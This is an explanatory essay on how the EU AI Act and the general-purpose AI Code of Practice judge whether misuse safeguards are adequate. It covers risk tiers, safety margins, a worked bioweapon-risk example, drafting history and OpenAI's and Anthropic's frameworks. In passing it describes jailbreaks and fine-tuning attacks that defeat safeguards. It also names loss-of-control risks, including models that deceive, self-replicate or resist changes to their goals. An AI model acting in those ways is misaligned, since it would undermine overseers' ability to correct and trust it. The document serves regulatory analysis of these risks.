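# How the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice judges the adequacy of misuse mitigations

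## What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A smaller part covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and that companies use to build other products. In that part, Article 55 imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable models, meaning the companies that place them on the EU market.

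One of those duties is to mitigate serious risks, including the risk that someone uses a model to build a weapon or break into a power grid. Article 55 does not specify how good the mitigation has to be. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary rulebook from July 2025, is far more detailed, but it doesn't set a pass mark either, such as the share of attacks a safeguard must withstand. A provider has to show that its safeguards are "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" and that the remaining risk is "acceptable". The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can then examine the provider's case.

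### Which models fall under Article 55

A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the leading models improve and does not depend on a fixed list of dangerous abilities.

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the products that other firms build on the model. For example, the risk that a model guides an amateur through making a nerve agent would meet the definition if thousands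 of businesses had built that model into their products.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51(2) uses training compute as a proxy. The Act as adopted presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can estimate this total before training begins, but the proxy is rough, since two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model presents no systemic risk. Article 51(1) also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must keep a public list of systemic-risk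 models.

According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider places a model on the market, and so comes under these rules, not only when it sells access to the model itself but also when it builds the model into its own AI system and offers that system to others. There is an exception for purely internal uses, but it does not cover systemic-risk models. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

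### The four duties

Article 55(1) sets out the duties in four short points, (a) to (d). *Article 55*, a page in the online copy of the Act maintained by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, has the full wording.

Point (a) requires providers to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, so that systemic risks can be identified and mitigated. Under point (b), providers must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level and their sources, whether the risks stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. Under point (c), they must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Point (d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity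 protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Safeguards against misuse fall mainly under point (b), whose wording is the barest of the four. Point (a) requires evaluation protocols and tools to reflect the state of the art, and point (d) requires adequate protection, but point (b) has no such qualifier. It could be read as requiring providers to remove every systemic risk or only to make an honest effort, and its text does not settle which reading is right. The testing under point (a) narrows the range of readings a little, because a provider whose own testers have defeated a safeguard can hardly claim that the safeguard has dealt with the risk.

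The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, but did not change Articles 3(64), 3(65), 51 or 55. The text that the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces amends no article between 50 and 56, and its only changes to the definitions in Article 3 concern safety components and company size.

The omnibus amended Article 56(6), on the status of codes of practice. The official version on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, removes the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding legal instrument. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to Recital 41 of the omnibus, codes "have limited legal effect", and following one creates no presumption that a provider complies with the law. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved code of practice", although the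 approval procedure has been removed. The sensible reading, suggested by Recital 41, is that providers can rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### Where the Code came from and how it works

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it in a process with many stakeholders, and each of its three chapters had its own authors. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, applies only to the small number of companies with systemic-risk models. It was written by the chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, with six vice-chairs. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states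 sit, later confirmed that the three chapters together are an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

The chapter's ten Commitments set out a repeating process and the documentation for it. Under Commitment 1, each signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) writes a Framework, its standing document on how it assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risk. The process begins with Commitment 2, under which the signatory identifies the risks that stem from its model and develops scenarios for how each could arise. Under Commitment 3, it analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling the pathways to harm, estimating the probability and severity of the harm, and continuing to monitor after release. Under Commitment 4, it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

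If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory has to put mitigations in place and repeat the process, starting from risk identification, before proceeding. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, including safeguards against misuse. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model against theft and unauthorised access. A signatory has to complete the full process in Measure 1.2 at least before it places the model on the market, and repeat it when something has materially undermined the earlier case for accepting the risk. In between, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has set itself, for instance whenever training has used a certain amount of computation.

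The other four Commitments let people outside the development team see what has happened. Commitment 7 requires providers to send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies placing a particular model on the market. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents and sets deadlines for first reports, from two days when a model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. Commitment 10 covers internal records and public summaries. Commitment 8 divides responsibility inside the company into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the usual methods of legal interpretation to Commitment 8 and offers providers a checklist.

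Commitment 3 of the Code mostly elaborates the duty to evaluate in Article 55(1), Commitment 6 the duty of cybersecurity, and Commitment 9 the duty to report incidents. The Code adds the most to point (b), which says only that providers must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. Article 55 does not use the word "acceptable". The Code introduces the idea that a provider should set criteria for acceptable risk, measure its model against them and hold the model back if it fails.

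### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as having signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The totals matter less than which frontier developers are missing, because many of the smaller companies on the list have no systemic-risk model and so no use for the Safety and Security chapter.

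xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not one of them for present purposes. It signed the Safety and Security chapter and neither of the others, which means that it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. As regards safeguards against misuse, it has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Google.

Joel Kaplan, who ran Meta's global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, noted Meta's absence from the first list of signatories, and the company was still not on the list in September 2026. Kaplan's second complaint has some merit. Article 55 does not mention, for example, the five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation that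 a Model Report must contain. But a duty to "mitigate" has to mean something in practice, and the Code is a voluntary document that describes one way to meet that duty without enlarging it for companies that don't sign. Meta has since accepted a separate European code on the transparency of AI-generated content, as De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, but that code has no bearing on Article 55.

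The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and none of them was on the Commission's list in September 2026. Article 55 binds any provider that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the Code. Providers that have not signed must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The AI Office has had the power to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026.

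### Which of the specified risks are risks of misuse

Signatories have to search for many kinds of systemic risk. Every signatory must assess the four specified in Appendix 1.4, regardless of what else it finds.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials. Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Both include cases in which a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve, so they cover novices who could not have acted before as well as experts who can now do more damage. Apart from CBRN accidents, these are risks of deliberate misuse.

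Harmful manipulation can arise with or without misuse. The entry covers the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. An organisation that uses a model to run a covert campaign before an election is misusing it. However, in Appendix 1.3, Samwald and colleagues also list a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a possible source of systemic risk. A model with that tendency could mislead people without any user asking it to.

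Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes in Appendix 1.4 lie largely in the model itself: misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, and resistance to changes in its goals. It can therefore happen without any malicious user, and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing to prevent it. Misuse could also lead to loss of control, since a person could deliberately remove a model's safeguards and let it run uncontrolled, but most of the work on loss of control concerns how models behave rather than who uses them.

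The open-ended part of the search for risks can also cover misuse. The examples in Appendix 1.1 include risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, both of which users can produce deliberately.

### The main kinds of misuse safeguard

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model to cause serious harm, or makes it harder for them to do so. The Code's term, "safety mitigation", also covers measures against loss of control. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples but requires none of them. Four of the eight matter most for preventing misuse.

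The earliest mitigation is to filter the training data, removing material that the developer does not want the model to learn from. The example in Measure 5.1 is data that could give the model undesirable tendencies, but a developer can also remove technical literature on weapons, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to pass on. This is difficult because dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Recital (f) of the Code reflects this overlap by encouraging methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

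Refusal training comes later. The developer fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a smaller set of examples, until it declines certain requests or gives unhelpful answers to them. The model may still contain the relevant knowledge, but it is less likely to output it.

Input and output filters are programs separate from the model, often smaller AI models. They check what the user sends and what the main model is about to return, and block or flag anything that looks dangerous. Monitoring examines the same inputs and outputs over a longer period and can reveal a user who keeps trying to misuse the model.

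Staged access controls who may use the model. A provider can limit a powerful version to vetted users, extend access as it learns from experience, or initially withhold the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has downloaded the parameters can run the model on their own computers, where the provider's filters and account checks no longer apply. Safeguards built into the model remain in the downloaded copy, but whoever has it can try to remove them through further training. Signatories therefore have to consider the model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards.

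The remaining examples include tools that help other companies reduce the risk and techniques that would give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. The list ends with an open category for "other emerging safety mitigations".

Measure 5.1 names two ways people defeat such safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Anyone who can send the model inputs can try one, including an ordinary customer. A fine-tuning attack is further training that removes or weakens the safeguards. It requires access to the model's parameters or to a service through which the provider lets customers train the model.

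### Three ways to write a rule

A regulator who wants safeguards of a certain quality can write the rule in different ways, and a factory shows the choice well.

Suppose the factory makes food. The law may require staff to wash their hands on entering, clean the machines after every shift and sign a log. This is a process-based rule, so the factory complies by taking the prescribed steps, even if a customer still falls ill. An inspector can easily check compliance by reading the log, but the steps may be the wrong ones or become outdated.

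A legal limit on how much soot may leave the same factory's chimney is an outcome-based rule. The owner may install a filter, change the fuel or shut down a furnace, and the inspector checks only how much soot comes out. Such a rule lets the owner find new methods and does not reward procedures that achieve nothing. However, it requires a result that somebody can measure, and a clean record proves little about the risk of a catastrophe that may never have happened before.

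Suppose finally that the factory stores explosive chemicals. No official knows the site well enough to prescribe every precaution, and nobody wants to wait for an explosion to find out whether they worked. So the law requires the owner to work out what could go wrong, choose controls, justify them in a written hazard plan and follow the plan. This is a management-based rule. It uses the firm's knowledge of its plant, but it depends heavily on the firm's good faith and on whether the official who reads the plan can see its weak points.

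The wording of a rule often shows whether it imposes a duty of result or a duty of effort. Article 4 of the AI Act used to oblige companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026, the omnibus has instead required them to take measures to support it, and the article now states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The omnibus did not change "assess and mitigate" in Article 55(1)(b), which neither sets a level to reach nor states that effort is enough.

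## Who decides that a risk is acceptable, and how

The provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* regulates how a signatory writes those criteria, how it applies them and what it may do with the result. The Code's glossary defines "systemic risk acceptance criteria" as the criteria in the Framework by which signatories decide whether risks are acceptable, but has no entry for "acceptable".

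### From tiers to a decision

Under Measure 4.1, the provider first defines systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels on a scale, for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must describe what the model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. They may also include other elements, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4. For other risks, the provider may use another kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

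The rule about an unreached tier requires only that the scale extend past the current model, so that the provider has to think about the next level before a model gets there. It does not require the provider to declare any tier off limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares Measure 4.1 with companies' own policies, paraphrases it as a duty to establish "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". That is stronger than the text, because a tier measures capability, and a model in a high tier can still pose an acceptable risk if it has good safeguards.

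The provider therefore has to describe how it will use the tiers to determine whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. It also has to justify how using them this way "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this step as comparing the provider's risk estimates with predefined tiers. The comparison isn't straightforward, because a risk estimate concerns the probability and severity of harm, while a tier concerns what the model is able to do. Measure 3.4 also lets the provider express the estimate in words, such as "moderate". For misuse, the tier and the risk differ mainly because of safeguards. The tier shows how much the model could help an attacker without them, while the risk depends on how much help the attacker actually gets.

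All this goes into the Framework. Measure 1.1(2) also requires a high-level description of the safety and security mitigations that the provider would need at each tier. The provider has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It can revise the Framework later, as long as it explains how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office access to the new version within five business days. A provider could thus move a tier after seeing its test results, but the AI Office would be able to see the change.

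### The safety margin

When the provider applies its criteria, it has to leave a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1 the margin must take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of three things:

- "systemic risk sources", for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- "systemic risk assessments", for example because the testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been wrong before;
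- "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations", for example because of "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

The last item matters most for misuse. A provider that has measured how well its filter works in the laboratory can't assume it will work as well in the real world, where thousands of people will look for ways around it and share what they find.

Testers do miss things. In the public log of changes to its voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that an October 2024 review found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Margins are also hard to quantify. An earlier version of the policy had mentioned a sixfold buffer for scaling up models, but the same review found that in one domain the company had not designed its evaluations to establish that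 buffer. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal in both cases.

The Code sets no numerical safety margin. The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so the provider decides its size. Under Appendix 3.5, a provider that has looked for a qualified independent evaluator and found none must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which is a reason to widen the margin.

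### What follows from the verdict

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, use or sell access to a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, while it carries out another round of mitigation and assessment.

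If a provider judges the risks acceptable, Measure 7.2 requires it to justify that judgement in detail in the Model Report, including details of the safety margins. The provider must also set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. Stating the conditions is probably the most useful of these duties, because it commits the provider, before release, to what would count as evidence that it was wrong.

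### A worked example

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that is strong in biology. The provider's Framework has three tiers of biological risk. To find out which tier the model falls into, the provider runs a trial in which people with basic laboratory training attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a known biological weapon.

In tier 1, people who use the model complete about as many tasks as people who have only the internet. In tier 2, people who use the model complete at least twice as many as the internet-only group. In tier 3, the model can design a new agent more dangerous than any known one. No model has reached tier 3, so the scale meets the requirement to include an unreached tier.

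Under the Framework, tier 1 needs only refusal training. Tier 2 also needs input and output filters, monitoring and identity checks. At tier 3, the provider will not release the model to the public. The risk at tier 2 is acceptable if no more than 5% of the people who seriously seek help with a weapon can get it despite the safeguards.

The provider first tests the model without safeguards. People who use it complete 1.7 times as many tasks as the internet group, which is below the tier 2 threshold. But after the provider released its previous model, outside testers got a third more performance out of it than the company's own staff had. The provider allows for the same underestimate here, which raises 1.7 to about 2.3, and treats the model as tier 2.

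The provider then adds the safeguards for tier 2 and hires people to attack them, 2% of whom get through. The provider's last set of filters let through five times as many people in its first six months of use as in testing, because users had passed jailbreaks to one another. Allowing for the same increase raises the 2% to 10%, which is over the 5% limit, so the provider may not release the model.

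The provider adds a second filter and reserves detailed virology help for vetted laboratories. It then repeats the assessment, starting with risk identification. This time 0.8% of the attackers get through, or 4% after applying the margin, and the provider releases the model. Its Model Report includes these figures and both allowances. It also lists two conditions that would undermine the justification: a jailbreak that defeats both filters and stays unfixed for more than a week, and a new software tool that greatly increases what the model can do in a laboratory.

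The provider has followed every step so far, but it still has to justify the 5% limit. Suppose it reasons that 200 people a year will seriously try to get help, that 5% of them, or 10 people, will succeed, and that each of the 10 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying out an attack. That gives 0.01 attacks a year, or about one a century. If the provider had chosen a 10% limit, the first set of safeguards would have passed with the same trial results, and the expected rate would have been one attack every 50 years.

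The provider can measure how many hired attackers get past a filter, but it has to guess how many people will try to build a weapon and how many of them would succeed with help. The risk estimate depends just as heavily on those guesses as on the measurement. Even if every figure were right, somebody would still have to decide whether one attack a century is acceptable, when a single attack might kill thousands of people. The Code leaves this decision to the provider in the first instance.

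### Is the standard circular?

The example points to an objection, which runs as follows:

1. Under Commitment 5, safeguards are adequate if they make the systemic risk acceptable.
2. Under Commitment 4, the risk is acceptable if it meets the provider's criteria.
3. The provider writes the criteria and can rewrite them.
4. The Code sets no level of risk that the criteria may not exceed.
5. Safeguards are therefore adequate whenever the provider has chosen criteria that they meet.

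If the argument is correct, the Code requires only that a provider write down its standards and follow them. A provider with low standards could then comply as fully as one with high standards.

The third and fourth premises are true. A company can revise its own criteria quickly. Anthropic's voluntary policy, for example, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the 26 May version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi concluded that "the central principle is trust", because the company can change the text at any time. But frequent revision is not evidence of bad faith, since Measure 1.3 of the Code requires signatories to keep their Frameworks up to date, and a threshold that no longer fits the threat should change.

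The first premise is incomplete because Measure 5.1 separately requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under attack. A provider can't meet that requirement merely by accepting more risk.

The second premise is the weakest. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to justify how using its criteria ensures that the risk is acceptable. There would be nothing to justify if "acceptable" meant only "meets the provider's criteria", so the requirement makes sense only if a risk can meet the criteria and still be unacceptable. The same goes for the detailed justification in the Model Report. On the better reading, the criteria are the provider's attempt to identify acceptable risks, and that attempt can fail.

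The requirement that tiers and other criteria be "appropriate" supports this reading. The glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and recital (i) calls for a purposive interpretation of the whole chapter. Suppose a provider set its only demanding biological tier so high that no model could reach it in the next ten years. The tier would meet the formal conditions of being measurable, based on capabilities and not yet reached. The provider would still breach the Measure, because the tier would never trigger a safeguard and so would be useless for mitigating the risk.

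This rules out sham criteria, but it helps much less in choosing between 5% and 10% in the example, because either figure would trigger real safeguards and a provider could reasonably argue for either.

The safety margin also helps, because it can only make the provider more cautious and obliges it to deal with unfavourable evidence, such as the poor record of its last filter. But the provider sets the limit from which the margin is measured, and a modest margin will not make up for a limit that is far too lenient.

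A company could follow the prescribed structure for a Framework and still set a lenient standard for acceptable risk. For example, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for writing a Framework, drawn mainly from the Code. The template has sections on risk acceptance, mitigations and their effectiveness, with a mix of example wording and placeholders. METR cautioned that the template might not fully adhere to the Code and did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

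A provider that follows its own criteria can still be wrong about whether a risk is acceptable, so the strict form of the objection fails. A weaker form holds, because the Code contains no figure that could prove the provider wrong. Anyone who disagrees has to challenge the provider's reasons, for example by arguing that the scenario was too narrow or that the estimate ignored known jailbreaks. How far the AI Office can press such a disagreement depends on its powers under the Act.

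### What changed after the third draft

The drafters had considered stricter requirements for providers, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) handled risk acceptance differently in several respects.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, tendencies, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm or risk estimates, alone or combined | Capabilities, with other measures as optional additions |
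| The tier every scale needs | One at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without appropriate mitigations | One that the model has not reached |
| Outside reference point | Best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or experts, or AI Office guidance, where available | None in Measure 4.1 |
| Mitigations in the Framework | As much detail as the science allows, with foreseeable limitations | A high-level description for each tier |
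| Safety margin | "Sufficiently wide", and quantitative where possible | "Appropriate", with no preference for numbers |
| Decision to proceed | The comparison with the criteria will "inform" it | The provider may proceed only if the risk is acceptable |

The most important change is the loss of the draft's "unacceptable systemic risk tier". The draft's example for cyber offence was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no higher cost than human experts. Each provider would have had to describe a similar level of risk for its own models and call it unacceptable. A June 2025 report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this is valuable because defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Under the final text, a provider can describe all its risk tiers without stating the level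 of risk at which it would stop.

The circle existed before the change, because the provider would also have chosen the unacceptable tier, and the draft allowed that good mitigations might make even that tier tolerable. The link to endorsed best practices would have done more to break the circle, because it relied on a standard from outside the company. Only a little of that link remains, in recital (i), which requires signatories to read the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act.

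Signatories now describe the limitations of their safety mitigations in the Model Report rather than the Framework. The draft required a provider to state in its Framework, where appropriate, that no mitigation yet existed for a given tier, but the final text has no equivalent. The draft also made providers consider whether a risk they had found acceptable still warranted further mitigation before they proceeded. Measure 4.2 of the final text lets them proceed once the risk is acceptable.

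The final text is stricter about the decision to proceed. In the draft Commitments that the European Commission published, providers only had to let the comparison with the criteria inform that decision. Now they cannot proceed if the risk does not meet the criteria. This changes less in practice than the wording suggests, because Measure II.5.2 of the draft already told providers to reduce an unacceptable risk before continuing. The final text also adds a duty to act when a risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, which is a more substantial change.

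The second draft of the Code would have required risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The third draft dropped this requirement because it contradicted the flexibility that providers had in defining their tiers. As a result, tier 2 at one company need not correspond to tier 2 at another. The third draft also dropped the numerical performance indicators in earlier versions. For several Measures, the drafters explained that such indicators were vulnerable to gaming, meaning that a company could reach the number without achieving its purpose. This is a serious argument against a pass mark.

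### How OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document is both the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code and the framework that a California law on frontier AI requires.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for weapons risks. In tier 1, the model gives little advantage over public information, or only minor help to experts. In tier 2, it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. In tier 3, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI measures the help in tier 2 against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is sensible because it prevents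 a provider from arguing that its model adds little to what other AI models already offer.

The tiers for cyber offence follow a similar pattern, from a model that helps with known attack methods to one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.

OpenAI applies a margin to these tiers. It treats a one-off capability test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This deals well with faulty testing. The summary also mentions safety margins in general, but does not explain how the company allows for safeguards that fail.

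It is even vaguer about what the safeguards must achieve. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". The summary does not give an acceptable level for any tier, or match safeguards to tiers as Measure 1.1(2) requires. The unpublished version may do so, since the Code allows companies to publish a summary and remove sensitive details. The summary's two figures, 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage from a single incident, help define which harms count as severe but do not limit how probable those harms may be.

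The same formula appears in OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025). Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The criticism also applies to the 2026 summary.

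The problem is clearer for harmful manipulation, because Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified risks and OpenAI's summary has none for this one. The company describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. That may well be right technically, since an influence campaign is easier to recognise in use than in a test. But unless the unpublished Framework contains tiers for harmful manipulation, OpenAI has not met that part of the Measure.

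Anthropic splits its commitments between its Frontier Compliance Framework, which addresses legal requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may differ from what the law requires. Anthropic introduced the framework in December 2025 as the document for California's law "and other regulatory requirements", with a tiered system for evaluating what models can do. In February 2026, it named the EU's codes of practice among the requirements it addresses through public documents, including the framework.

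In its voluntary policy, Anthropic sets capability thresholds and maps mitigations to them, which is close to the structure of Measures 1.1 and 4.1. Since February 2026 it has also published Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. These reports come closer than a scale of capabilities does to estimating actual harm, on which acceptability depends. The Code requires measurable tiers, but this does not remove the difficulty of applying thresholds. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

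The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the company's promise to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level. This change began in an earlier rewrite of the policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, judged that rewrite better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but feared that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

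The change to Anthropic's voluntary policy has less effect on models on the EU market than it seems to. Anthropic has signed the Code, and Measure 4.2 bars signatories from proceeding without acceptable risk, with no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic can drop the promise from its voluntary policy, but while it remains a signatory, it has made much the same promise to the AI Office.

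## What "appropriate" and "state of the art" demand

A provider that finds a risk unacceptable has to add safeguards before it can proceed, and Measure 5.1 requires those safeguards to be "appropriate". The Code defines that word using two other terms, "best practice" and "state of the art". The three terms determine whether a provider can satisfy the Code by matching its competitors' safeguards or has to exceed them.

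### The three definitions

In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define the terms as follows:

- A *best practice* is a method that providers of systemic-risk models accept as one of those that best assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time.
- The *state of the art* is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- *Appropriate* means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider may achieve that purpose through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative still.

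The definition of best practice relies on the views of all providers of systemic-risk models, including those that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta. These providers are few, compete with one another, and would bear the cost of any method they accepted as best. They have less control over the state of the art, because a university laboratory can advance it by publishing a better defence against jailbreaks, even if no provider adopts the defence.

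Unlike "state of the art", "appropriate" concerns whether a method achieves its purpose, not how advanced it is. An old and common safeguard can be appropriate if it works.

The drafting principles of the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, also required the Code's own requirements to be "suitable", "necessary" and not excessively burdensome for what they achieved. This resembles the proportionality test that EU courts apply, in which a measure is necessary only if no less burdensome one would work equally well. If "necessary" has the same meaning in the glossary, a provider need not buy an expensive safeguard when a cheaper one would work equally well. However, the glossary's definition doesn't mention excessive burdens, so a provider can't argue from it alone that the only effective safeguard is too expensive.

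### How "state of the art" changed during drafting

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) defined state-of-the-art mitigations as those that best reflect research, technology and experience and use the best-known procedures. Under this definition, mitigations should also be proportionate to the risk and need not reduce every risk as far as possible.

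The glossary in the third draft of the Code, published by the European Commission, counted a method as state of the art if industry consensus reasonably regarded it as being at the forefront, or if the AI Office confirmed this in guidance. For model evaluations, the AI Office could also list methods that were not good enough.

The final definition drops both. Companies can no longer define the state of the art by agreeing among themselves, which is an improvement, and their consensus now counts only towards best practice. But the definition also no longer makes anyone responsible for identifying the forefront. The AI Office can still issue guidance, which signatories must follow when interpreting the Code. Until it does, a provider and an official who disagree about the state of the art have no agreed document to consult.

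German law has a more settled vocabulary for such standards. The Federal Constitutional Court described three levels in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor. The lowest is the "generally accepted rules of technology", which most practitioners accept and have proved in use. The middle level is the "state of the art" (*Stand der Technik*), the forefront of technical development, which most practitioners may not have reached. The highest is the "state of science and technology", under which an operator must take whatever precautions scientists currently consider necessary. If those precautions aren't yet technically feasible, the authority may not license the plant.

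The Code's "best practice" roughly matches the "generally accepted rules" in German law, and its "state of the art" is closest to the German term of the same name. But German pollution law counts a technique as state of the art only if its practical suitability appears assured, and the Code has no such condition. The Code's definition includes the forefront of research, so a promising laboratory prototype might count. EU law gives its terms their own meaning, so the German scale is useful only for comparison.

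### What the recitals add

Recitals in EU legislation help readers interpret the rules that follow but don't create duties of their own. The Code's recitals play much the same role, and three of them affect how good a safeguard has to be.

In recital (a), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" for a measure to be appropriate. They need not do so if a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk.

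This exception seems to have started as a rule about testing. Measure II.4.4 of the third draft let a provider skip sophisticated evaluations if a simple but rigorous one had conclusively ruled out a given level of risk. That makes sense for tests. If a model can't answer undergraduate biology questions, a month-long laboratory trial isn't needed to show that it can't design a virus.

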